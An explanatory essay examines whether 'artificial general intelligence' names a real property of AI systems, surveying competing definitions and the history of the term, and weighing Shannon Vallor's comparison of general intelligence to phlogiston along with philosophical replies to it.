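# Is general intelligence a property of AI systems? The dispute over the concept of artificial general intelligence

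## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and what is in dispute?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with broad competence rather than skill at one kind of task. Most people who use the term compare that competence with a human being's. Several AI companies have made AGI their stated goal, and government officials hold meetings about it. In September 2026, executives of Nvidia and OpenAI said that AGI had arrived, but the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. No agreed definition exists. Researchers disagree about how much an AGI must be able to do, how well, and compared with whom, and some doubt that the phrase describes anything.

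### Breadth and level

A narrow AI system does one kind of thing. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, could play nothing else. A large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word in a text, is the standard example of a more general system because the same model can draft a letter, explain a tax form and write a computer program. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (December 2024) still illustrated the gap with two systems, one that wrote bedtime stories and one that beat anyone at Go, and added that no single system did both.

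Generality is the breadth of tasks or environments in which a system does well, as distinct from how well it does in any one of them. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026), describes a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models as general even though they could barely put a paragraph together.

The best-known attempt to separate generality from performance is Levels of AGI, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023. It sorts systems into narrow and general, then grades each kind by performance. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled human or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms all humans. Under this scheme, AlphaGo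 is a narrow Virtuoso and the chatbots of 2024 are Emerging AGI.

Generality is not fully separate from performance. Morris and colleagues measure generality by the range of tasks on which a system "reaches a target performance threshold", so it depends on where the threshold is set. Suppose that system A handles a hundred kinds of office task as well as a beginner but only ten of them as well as a professional, while system B handles forty kinds as well as a professional and no others. A is more general if the threshold is a beginner's performance, but B is more general if it is a professional's.

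There are other complaints about the scheme. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, prefer several degrees of generality to a division into narrow and general. Their five degrees depend on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are, according to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Morris and colleagues also did not specify which tasks to use, or how many a system must manage before it stops being narrow, a gap that matters more in practice and that Scientific American pointed out in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024).

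### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of goods molecule by molecule. The paper warned that this technology and advanced AI could set off an arms race. Gubrud used the phrase for systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could stand in for people in nearly "any phase of industrial or military operations". Such systems need not be conscious, as long as they can replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, quotes the definition without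 the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound more like a statement about minds than it was.

Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's phrase, and the term came into use by another route. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on how to build machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that the working title was "Real AI", which seemed too provocative, and that Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" instead. (Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date this to 2001.) Goertzel liked the echo of the general factor, or *g*, a statistical summary of the positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. But he also thought "general" was a weak point of the name, since "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general".

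In the book's account, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, an AGI has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted a machine that could learn what nobody had prepared it for, whereas Gubrud wanted to know what human work a machine could take over. Both ideas are still current, and much of the present disagreement is between them.

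The people who took up the term in the 2000s also meant it as a protest. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that it appealed to researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov, and who wanted to return to AI's original aim of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took the term as a slight. In Bryson's view, it arbitrarily split the field into people doing serious work and people wasting their time, although some of the "narrow" work on games later advanced the whole field.

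Goertzel recalls in an interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser 2013), that at a first AGI workshop in Bethesda in 2006 it became clear that many AI researchers had AGI projects but kept quiet about them because they feared for their reputations. A yearly conference followed, starting in 2008.

The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, writes that firms such as OpenAI adopted the term "AGI" in the 2010s, at first as shorthand for a machine that would rival and then surpass human intelligence, and later as a central part of their marketing. The term then entered discussions of security policy. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, covers a subject close to Gubrud's. In January 2026 two members of the US Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, joined security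 experts at a meeting on AGI and global risk, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026).

### How the meaning slipped

The meaning of the term has narrowed over time. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), AGI at first meant a machine that could do any task a human could, including making coffee or fixing a car. Later it meant any task a human could do at a computer, and then only most of the "economically valuable" ones among those. According to Mitchell, the common definitions stopped including the physical world because robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs.

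While the range of tasks in definitions of AGI shrank, the required level of performance rose. Musser reports that generality has merged with superhuman intelligence, which earlier researchers treated separately as artificial superintelligence. Goertzel told Musser that "The human level is an arbitrary point" on the way to something higher. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence or want to know whether the machine is conscious. Under one definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), AI reaches AGI when it outdoes the smartest humans at every human cognitive skill.

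AGI is easier to reach if its definition covers a narrower range of tasks and harder if it requires a higher level of performance, so dates given under different definitions can't be compared. Musser thinks AI met some older definitions several years ago, but that today's systems still lack faculties that other definitions treat as essential.

### Three definitions and one system

Three short definitions show how far apart the verdicts can fall.

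- **Human-level cognition.** Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".
- **Economic performance.** OpenAI's charter speaks of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".
- **Efficient learning.** François Chollet, the researcher who designed the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, identifies intelligence with how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it.

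Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a score of 100 on a scale that gives ten points to each of ten areas of cognition, drawn from a leading theory of human mental abilities. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, scored 57, with zero for storing new long-term memories. A later model with full marks in the other nine areas but still zero for memory would score 90 and fall short of AGI. With a good filing system, that same model might outperform people at most paid work and so meet the economic definition. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this kind of result and say explicitly that they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level AI".

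Learning ability is distinct from both. A bright ten-year-old can pick up an unfamiliar game in a few minutes and would do well by Chollet's standard, but is not a well-educated adult and cannot hold down most jobs. Conversely, a machine trained on millions of examples of every existing occupation could do the work better than the people who used to do it, yet need thousands more examples before it could manage a new game.

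Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tried something similar on a real claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up if broad performance on tasks was enough, but failed on DeepMind's levels, the ten-area score and Chollet's standard. Aguilera Briones could not decide on the economic definition because evidence that the systems were replacing workers was lacking. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the evidence, from 2024 and 2025, is now old. The AGI Society reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on the third version of Chollet's test, depending on the software that connected the model to it. The organisation behind the test warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Some of the verdicts may therefore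 have changed, but the definitions still measure different things.

Researchers even define "human-level" differently. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a machine with a well-educated adult, and Morris and colleagues with skilled adults. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system could beat the median adult in that sample and still fall well short of skilled adults.

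### Three questions that people run together

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) traces much of the confusion about AGI to people using different definitions without saying so. Settling on one definition would help but leave three questions open.

One dispute is over whether the concept refers to anything. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American, "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural". If Gopnik is right, even a carefully built test of general intelligence measures something else.

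If the concept does refer to a property, several things might have it: the trained model alone, the model with its harness (the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions), a system paired with a particular set of tasks, or a whole society of people and machines. Burnell and colleagues choose to measure the system with all its built-in tools. They admit the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when someone builds a better harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. But a property can depend on its surroundings and still be real, just as a suitcase's weight is real even though it is lower on the Moon than on Earth.

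People also dispute whether the concept of AGI is useful, which is a separate question from whether AGI exists or could exist. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal, and someone could agree with them while believing that AGI is possible. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News about current models: "I don't think it matters whether or not they're artificially generally intelligent". That leaves open whether they are. Gopnik has also called AGI "a very good marketing slogan", which could be true even if general intelligence exists. A concept can also be useful without describing anything real. Planners rely on the average household, for example, although no actual household has a fraction of a child.

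### The three positions

Three positions differ on whether general intelligence exists and on what has it. People who hold the same position may still disagree about whether the concept is useful.

The **system view** is that generality is a property an AI system or a mind has in itself. The system has it however well or badly a test measures it, and even if nobody tests for it. The property can come in degrees. Goertzel denies that anything is totally general, but holds that some systems are more general than others. Agüera y Arcas takes the system view of language models, and argues that they became general when they mastered language, because there was then no fixed limit on what people could ask of them.

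The **context view** is that a system can be general only relative to something else, such as a set of tasks, an environment, a technical setup or a society. "This system is general" is therefore incomplete, like "this town is north", but it can be plainly true or false once someone supplies the missing part. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes this point about "human-level" intelligence, which has no standard human comparison group, no agreement on which tasks count or how much weight each one gets, and no fixed budget of resources. A broader version, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take from the researcher Attard-Frost, holds that agents, their environments and the people who measure them produce intelligent performance together.

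The **rejection view** is that "general intelligence" names nothing real, and that science and policy should drop the term. The philosopher Shannon Vallor is among its defenders. Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists, arguing that different problems call for different abilities, which can work against each other. For example, young children learn fast and flexibly but, for related reasons, are poor long-term planners. Someone who holds the rejection view can grant that a machine does many things well, but will want to list them one by one. On this view, specifying a set of tasks or a comparison group does not make the phrase useful, because the result is a statement about those tasks, and the word "intelligence" adds nothing to it.

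## What is Shannon Vallor's argument that the concept is empty, and does it hold?

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh and former AI ethicist at Google, defends the rejection view by comparing general intelligence to phlogiston. Most chemists believed in this substance in the mid-eighteenth century, but none do today. If Vallor is right, it makes no sense to ask how close AI companies are to AGI, or whether they have already built it.

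### What Vallor has said, and where

Vallor made the comparison on 2 October 2025, the day of a meeting in London to mark 75 years since Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it can pass for a human in conversation. According to the Royal Society's *Celebrating the 75th anniversary of the Turing Test* (2025), the programme for the day, Vallor sat on the panel about what AGI is or will be, with the neuroscientist Anil Seth and William Isaac of Google DeepMind. A blogger in the audience, malm, in *75 Years of the Turing Test*, recalls that most of the panel thought AGI was not a useful goal, which left Isaac, the only speaker from a company, somewhat isolated. Vallor dismissed the concept as meaningless, according to The New World's *Was the Turing Test always meaningless?*

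Late that evening she summed up the argument on the social network Bluesky, in a post that opens 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a blog reply to it. General intelligence, Vallor wrote, is an outmoded scientific concept that "does not refer to anything real", and "a richer scientific frame" can do better whatever explaining it once did. (Another blog post, Sciencibility's *AI language models killed the Turing test* (2025), describes Vallor as finding AGI "empirically empty", but that phrase is the blogger's.)

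Her longest statement is the abstract of a 2026 seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, hosted by Melanie Mitchell. In it, Vallor challenges the "conceptual coherence" of general intelligence and asks scientists to help "delegitimise its use in both research and policy", as their predecessors did with phlogiston and the aether. The seminar was closed to the public. The London meeting was recorded, and Marcus recommends the video in *The Grand AGI Delusion*, partly for Vallor's "eviscerating remarks". But the argument is known from talks and summaries rather than a paper, so any step-by-step version of it is partly a reconstruction.

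Vallor's work from 2024 contains a different complaint. In the book *The AI Mirror*, she says chatbots reflect human intelligence without having any, much as a bathroom mirror shows a face that has no warmth or depth. In an essay for the magazine Noema, *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she objects to how the meaning of AGI changed. For decades, she writes, researchers meant a machine equivalent to a human mind, and IBM's definition still includes "a self-aware consciousness". OpenAI then replaced this meaning with its economic definition, a change Vallor calls a "bait-and-switch".

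That complaint presupposes that AGI once meant something. In an interview that year, Nautilus' *AI Is the Black Mirror* (2024), Vallor said that "we haven't made AGI and we're nowhere near it", which suggests that AGI could exist. She may have changed her mind, but the remark could also be consistent with her view that the concept is empty. She told Nautilus that she was "not opposed in principle" to building machine minds, and the Noema essay describes human intelligence as "a rich suite of capabilities". She may think that someone could build a machine with all of these capabilities, but that neither the machine nor a human being would have an additional property called general intelligence.

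Vallor also holds that thinking requires experience, and that today's AI has none. The comparison with phlogiston does not depend on these claims, so someone who believed that chatbots were conscious could still accept the comparison.

### The argument in steps

Put in order, the argument has three premises.

1. Researchers introduced the concept of general intelligence to explain intelligent performance.
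2. A set of distinct capabilities explains that performance better.
3. Scientists should drop a concept when other concepts do its explanatory work better.

It follows that scientists should drop the concept of general intelligence.

Suppose someone speaks five languages and can repair any engine, but gets lost on the way home. Calling this person highly intelligent loosely explains the languages and the engines, but makes the getting lost puzzling. Separate abilities for language, mechanical reasoning and navigation explain all three, and they also suggest what would happen if one ability were damaged. Premise 2 requires this kind of improvement in explanation. Whether the separate abilities leave nothing for general intelligence to explain is an empirical question, and the main evidence against the premise is the general factor, *g*.

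Even if all three premises are true, they show only that scientists should stop using the concept to explain things. It does not follow that the concept refers to nothing real, as Vallor also claims in her post. Doctors once treated fever as a disease in its own right. They now explain it by infections and other causes, and the concept of fever explains much less than it once did, but people still have fevers.

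An account of what "general intelligence" means would close the gap. The philosopher David Papineau (1996) discusses a parallel argument, that there are no beliefs if the brain contains no states with a certain causal structure. He points out that this depends on whether having that structure is part of the definition of "belief", and concludes that there may be no definite answer. The same goes for general intelligence. If the term means a single inner faculty that produces all clever behaviour, and there are only separate capabilities, then nothing has general intelligence. If it means competence across a wide range of tasks, finding only separate capabilities would just explain how a person or a machine comes to have it.

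Much of the dispute depends on whether "general intelligence" means an inner faculty or breadth of performance. Vallor's argument is strongest against the inner faculty, which is a supposed hidden cause like phlogiston. It has much less force against breadth, because calling a system general in that sense describes its performance without necessarily explaining it. Similarly, a decathlete is an all-rounder even though muscles, lungs and technique explain the performance.

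### What phlogiston explained, and why chemists dropped it

Chemistry World describes phlogiston as a hypothetical "fire-like element" that left a substance when it burned. Chemists thought a candle in a sealed jar went out because the air in the jar could hold no more phlogiston, and that charcoal left little ash because it was rich in phlogiston. They also thought that a metal heated in air often turned to powder because its phlogiston had escaped, and that heating the powder with charcoal restored the metal by returning phlogiston to it. This offered an explanation for smelting, which people had practiced for thousands of years.

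The science writer Philip Ball says in *Philip Ball argues that phlogiston was actually a pretty good idea* that chemists also used phlogiston to explain acidity, breathing and plant growth. The geologist James Hutton imagined a phlogiston cycle, in which plants took it up as a kind of fixed sunlight, some of them became coal, and the buried coal fed volcanoes. Ball compares this to the carbon and energy cycles of modern earth science.

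Weight was a serious difficulty because the powder left by a heated metal weighs more than the metal did, although the metal had supposedly lost something. Antoine Lavoisier explained the gain by proposing that the metal instead takes up oxygen from the air. The theories were mirror images of each other, as Ball notes, so much of the evidence fitted both. Around 1783 Joseph Priestley heated a lead powder in "inflammable air" (hydrogen) and watched the gas disappear as metallic lead formed. This would be expected if hydrogen were phlogiston and the lead were absorbing it. In Lavoisier's account, the hydrogen had combined with oxygen from the powder to make water.

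Chemists took longer to move from phlogiston to the oxygen theory than textbooks suggest. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang told Chemistry World that many respected chemists "didn't jump on the Lavoisier bandwagon". But the oxygen theory eventually explained most of what phlogiston had and also correctly accounted for the weights, so the episode broadly fits premise 3.

A counterpart to the weights is harder to find for general intelligence. In the summaries, Vallor does not name a measurement that conflicts with the concept. The post's other comparison, to the aether, may be closer to what Vallor has in mind. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves needed a medium, the aether, to travel through, as sound needs air. Experiments failed to detect the Earth's motion through it, but Hendrik Lorentz devised a version of the theory that could account for the failure.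 Physicists later gave up the aether largely because Albert Einstein's theory of relativity made it unnecessary. Vallor claims that psychologists and computer scientists likewise no longer need the concept of general intelligence.

### Did "phlogiston" really refer to nothing?

Philosophers of science have argued about this for decades, and phlogiston is not a clear-cut example of an empty concept. In *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, Rivat gives phlogiston and the aether as standard cases of terms that failed to refer, but adds that scientific realists usually respond that central parts of the old theories survived.

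Philip Kitcher considers each use of a word separately. When Priestley heated a red powder of mercury, he collected a gas in which a candle burned unusually brightly, and he called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston. The phrase describes nothing, since phlogiston never existed. But when Priestley used it for the gas he had collected, Kitcher says, he was talking about oxygen. Kitcher (1982) develops a general account of this kind of conceptual change, using the gene as the main example. Biologists kept the word while changing their minds about what a gene is, and in Kitcher's view they came to better understand what they had been talking about all along.

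A similar distinction is possible for AGI. An engineer who says that a model "has general intelligence", meaning that it can translate contracts, debug code and plan a holiday, may be referring to something real, even if the engineer's theory of what explains those abilities is wrong. Someone who says that general intelligence will "switch on" once a computer is large enough may be referring to nothing. The weak point in Kitcher's approach is that uses of a term can be hard to sort this way, because Priestley could have both the gas and the theory in mind in a single sentence, just as the engineer can have in mind both the model's abilities and a theory of what explains them.

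Dephlogisticated air is not phlogiston, but there is a case that the word "phlogiston" itself referred to something real. Hricko (2016), in *How and How Not to Be Whiggish About 'Phlogiston'*, argues that it sometimes referred to hydrogen, which several leading chemists of the time identified with phlogiston. He rejects the suggestion that it referred to free electrons, because that reads later science into the past. *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* (2011) holds that phlogiston theory captured some of the real causal structure of the world and that some of its central terms can count as referring. However, it concludes that reference is not the main issue for scientific realism.

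These objections all apply to the phrase "does not refer to anything real", not to the premises. A chemist could agree that Priestley sometimes meant oxygen and still want students to learn Lavoisier's vocabulary, and Vallor could say the same about AGI. Leaving reference out might even help her case. In *The Flight to Reference*, Bishop and Stich argue that philosophers always leave a crucial step undefended when they use a theory of reference to claim that a term does or does not refer, and then draw a conclusion about what exists. The argument about explanatory work does not have to rely on a theory of reference.

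### Can a concept lose its explanatory work and still deserve to stay?

Chang objects to premise 3. He thinks chemists should have kept phlogiston for longer and that science would have benefited. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, he uses the episode to argue that when philosophers cannot make sense of a historical event, the standard history may be at fault. Part of the case for phlogiston is that a theory can win overall and still explain some things less well than the theory it replaced. The phlogiston theory tied burning to something stored in fuel, which later chemists would describe as chemical energy, whereas Lavoisier attributed the heat of a fire to caloric, a weightless fluid that does not exist either. *Lost in Innovation*, a forum essay that draws on Chang, blames Lavoisier's followers for delaying the understanding of energy and electrons in chemistry "by decades", but argues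 for adding phlogiston's insights to Lavoisier's system rather than the reverse.

It is hard to know what would have happened, because by the 1780s the chemists who believed in phlogiston disagreed so much that it isn't clear which theory they should have kept. Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, argues that it was rational to eliminate phlogiston and would also have been rational to retain it. If so, the history of chemistry cannot show that a concept in this position must be abandoned. It does suggest checking what else would be lost. For general intelligence, the finding most at risk is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which a bare list of capabilities would leave unexplained.

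Temperature is a bigger problem for premise 3. The motion of molecules explains in more detail than temperature does why a gas expands, presses on its container and warms a cold hand. The premise implies that physicists should therefore have dropped the concept of temperature, but they made it exact instead. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, takes the example from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who used the term "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with a more precise one. Carnap judged the new concept by how closely it resembled the old one, how exact it was, how many general laws it helped to state and how simple it was. He thought explications should be judged as more or less satisfactory, and that it made little sense to ask whether one was correct.

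The new concept can differ a good deal from the old one. Carnap's example was "fish", which used to cover whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excluded mammals, and nobody concluded that fish did not exist. Chen believes intelligence can be redefined in the same way and proposes to define it, for both humans and machines, as the ability to make accurate predictions and benefit from them.

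Temperature survived when caloric did not, partly because temperature is a useful summary. Two objects at the same temperature exchange no net heat when they touch, whatever they are made of, and thermometers that work in different ways can give the same reading. To cover such cases, premise 3 needs to say that scientists should drop a concept when other concepts explain the same things better *and* it is not a good summary of anything. Vallor's argument would then have to show that breadth of competence is a poor summary, for instance because a system's success at fifty tasks is little evidence of how it will do on another. That may be true, particularly of AI, but the comparison with phlogiston does not establish it.

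Some philosophers share many of Vallor's doubts but stop short of eliminating the concept. In an interview, *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold 2026), the philosopher Tim Crane says that intelligence is a problematic idea and that arguments about it hide other arguments people should be having. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects a linear picture of intelligence but keeps the term "general intelligence". It holds that a few silly errors do not show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that an excellent IQ test score does not show that it has broad abilities. Revising the concept in this way is closer to what happened with temperature or fish than with phlogiston, which was abandoned.

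### The word-processor reply

In an October 2025 post, the blogger at 4gravitons accepts premise 2 but rejects premise 1. In computer science terms, the blogger writes, intelligence obviously consists of distinct capabilities. Machines differ in memory, processing speed, how well their algorithms handle larger inputs, and the data they learn from. So AGI may well be a mirage as a scientific goal, though it makes sense as a product.

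This account compares AGI to a word processor. "Processing words" is not a scientific kind. Typewriters did some of it before computers existed, and people still earn a living doing other parts of it. Yet anyone told that a program is a word processor has a good idea of what it does. In the 1960s the same work employed many specialised workers, mostly women, and the software changed offices enormously without doing everything a secretary did. AGI, on this account, would be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks, well enough, that people use it instead of hiring someone. The term refers to a set of tasks, however the machine does them, so it doesn't compete with the richer scientific frame.

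This is a good reply to the claim that AGI is meaningless, but it replaces the system view with a version of the context view. Whether a program is a word processor depends on what offices need, and whether a machine is an AGI would similarly depend on which jobs exist and what employers will pay for.

The bundle also changes over time. Togelius (2024) pointed out that when machines took over old work, people have always found new work, often of a kind nobody could have imagined. He finds it "preposterous" to claim that a technology would be better than people at work they come up with in response to it. If he is right, a machine could do every job on the 2025 list and still not make human work unviable, because people would have moved on to jobs that weren't on the list.

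One solution is to tie the bundle to a date, as in "most of the paid intellectual work of 2025". That definition is clear enough to test, but it becomes less interesting every year. Another is to require the machine to learn new kinds of work as quickly as people invent them. Togelius seems to assume that no machine will, but that prediction could be wrong. A machine that kept up would need some ability to learn unfamiliar things as well as a long list of skills, and explaining that ability would mean returning to the scientific question that the word-processor reply set aside.

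Vallor can accept that the product makes sense. She told Nautilus that AGI in the economic sense is "something that your boss can replace you with" and can be as mindless as a toaster. But she objects to calling it intelligence. In the Noema essay, she argues that once intelligence means what the market will pay for, people come to see themselves as slow machines for producing output and overlook whatever has no price, such as playing with a child.

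### The harm to policy, and the questions Vallor would ask instead

The claim that the concept is harmful is separate from the claim that it is empty. The concept of the aether was empty but did no great damage to public policy. The economic definition of AGI is fairly clear and, if the Noema essay is right, harmful.

In the Santa Fe abstract, the harm Vallor describes is mainly misdirected attention. She writes that policymakers around the world talk about preparing for AGI as if they had "no higher task". According to malm, she said more bluntly at the Royal Society that AGI "is always in the future", so people can overlook the harm it is doing now. Statements made in September 2026 have made this partly out of date. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there", as the AGI Society reports. A company that says AGI is here can't also use it as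 a reason to look only at the future. But Brockman offered no definition, so someone else could just as easily say AGI is still to come, and the vagueness that worried Vallor remains. The summaries of her argument don't provide evidence of how much attention the concept has diverted from present harms.

According to malm, Vallor proposes that we stop asking whether a machine is intelligent and ask "what exactly does the machine do?" In the abstract, she also proposes replacing "When will AGI arrive?" with the question of which cluster of intelligent capabilities, human or nonhuman, people and the planet need in order to survive and flourish but do not already have. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have made a related proposal in *Science*. Part of their approach, as the University of Cambridge's *Beyond the Turing test* describes it, is to ask whether a use of AI benefits society overall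 and over the longer term, including people other than the user.

These are more useful questions for a hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic system, or for a government deciding what research to fund. A hospital can find out how often the system misses a tumour, and it gains nothing from knowing whether the system is an AGI. But the question "what exactly does it do?" has no complete answer for a system that accepts any request in ordinary language. An inspector can try a few hundred tasks and then has to say something about the rest, and one way to do that is to describe how broad the system's abilities are. Like the blogger's bundle, Vallor's own "cluster" groups different capabilities under one heading, although she would choose them by what people and the planet need and the blogger by what employers pay for.

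## Does disagreement over the definition show that the concept is empty?

Vallor objects that general intelligence explains too little. Many other critics of AGI start from the fact that people who use the term can't agree on what it means. The disagreement is old. Aguilera Briones cites a survey that had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence two decades ago.

Disagreement over a definition doesn't make a concept empty, but it can be a sign that the concept is empty, depending on what causes the disagreement. Biologists have more than twenty definitions of "species", some based on interbreeding and others on ancestry, and hardly any of them doubt that tigers are a species. People who argue about what ghosts look like, however, never settle the matter, most likely because there are no ghosts.

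### Four faults and their remedies

| Fault | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the world fits the concept | Phlogiston | Drop it |
| Its borders are vague | Bald | Draw a line where a decision needs one |
| One word has several meanings | Bank | Use a separate word for each meaning |
| It contains a value judgement | Healthy | State the values and argue about them openly |

A concept can have one of these faults without the others. "The largest prime number" is precise, has a single meaning and expresses no values, but there is no such number. "Bald" has no exact cutoff, yet bald men exist. The lack of an agreed definition is therefore better evidence of vagueness, multiple meanings or conflicting values than of a concept that refers to nothing.

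In *When I say … essentially contested concept*, Bowker and Atkinson (2026) describe how medical schools keep trying to define "professionalism". Older accounts stressed the doctor's independence, while newer ones stress accountability to society. Bowker and Atkinson write that more precision helps with a vague concept and analysis helps with a confused one, but that imposing a single definition on an essentially contested concept removes what made people care about it.

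Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, makes the most sweeping charge in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a Journal of Cyber Policy article that treats AGI as an empty construct and calls it an "illusion" in its subtitle. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* quotes an earlier statement in which he called AGI "a meaningless concept".

Calling "AGI" meaningless is different from calling AGI an illusion, since a word can have a meaning even if nothing fits it. If "AGI" were meaningless, the executives' announcement in September 2026 that it had arrived would be neither true nor false. The disagreement over definitions gives little support to either charge, because it shows that the word has too many meanings. To show that AGI is an illusion, a critic would have to argue, for each of the main meanings, that nothing could fit it. That would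 be hard for the ten-area definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, since a well-educated adult is supposed to fit it already.

### The values inside the definitions

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) trace the disagreement to values. They call intelligence a thick concept, a philosophical term for a concept that both describes and evaluates. "Cruel", for example, describes how someone treats another person and condemns it. Calling behaviour intelligent likewise describes and praises it. They argue that AGI is also a thick concept because it builds on the concept of intelligence, so every definition of AGI includes a judgement about which abilities are worth having or building.

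One choice behind a definition of general intelligence is whether to measure it by money or paid work. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed asking a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Neither test counts unpaid work, such as looking after an elderly parent.

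Another choice is whether physical skill counts. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine could go into an ordinary American home and make coffee, whereas DeepMind's Levels of AGI leave out physical tasks. Definitions also differ on whether a machine must think like a human or only produce the same results, and on whether intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing. Most definitions count only skill at reaching a goal, so a machine that was very good at filling the world with paperclips would qualify as highly intelligent.

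Some of these judgements are easy to miss. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, while conceding that the models were bad at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. This implies that arithmetic and factual accuracy are less important, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that the essay gives no reason for that ranking. Even the Levels of AGI, which Morris and colleagues presented as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, involve such judgements. The best scale for assessing risks may not be the best for measuring progress, and anyone who designs a scale for risks must first decide which risks matter most.

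The classification shows convincingly that people who define AGI make choices, often without admitting it. It doesn't show that the options they choose between aren't real. A medical charity that funds research on hearts instead of kidneys makes a value judgement, even though both organs are real. *Unsocial Intelligence* doesn't claim otherwise. It treats the variety of definitions as an expected result of people wanting different things from machines, and it doesn't regard the values themselves as a flaw.

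### Six traps for research

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 paper by Blili-Hamelin and a larger group, turns from definitions to their effects. It names six traps and argues that talk of AGI makes them worse.

- **Illusion of Consensus.** A shared word makes people think they share a goal. Two laboratories may both be "working towards AGI" while one is trying to automate office work and the other to understand how children learn.
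- **Supercharging Bad Science.** Vague goals lead to claims that no experiment could refute. In one of the paper's examples, researchers described a model that linked objects to their wider visual setting as showing signs of "imagination", without checking whether this resembled the human faculty.
- **Presuming Value-Neutrality.** Researchers present a political or ethical choice as a technical one. The paper puts attempts to define a "universal intelligence" in this group.
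- **Goal Lottery.** A goal wins because of luck or incentives and not on its merits. Researchers chase top scores on popular benchmarks because high scores bring money and reputation, even when they say little about how a model will work in practice.
- **Generality Debt.** Developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The name comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for shortcuts that cost more to fix later. The paper counts eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of data and success on data the model has not seen.
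- **Normalized Exclusion.** A small group sets goals for a technology that is supposed to serve everyone, and leaves out the people it will affect as well as experts from other fields.

The remedies are to set more goals, make them more specific, and include more people in choosing them. The paper acknowledges that it can't rule out a better definition of AGI as a solution. It still favors giving up the goal, because AGI appeals to people as a single grand aim for the whole field, and because the term now excites people so much that careful researchers can't control how others use it.

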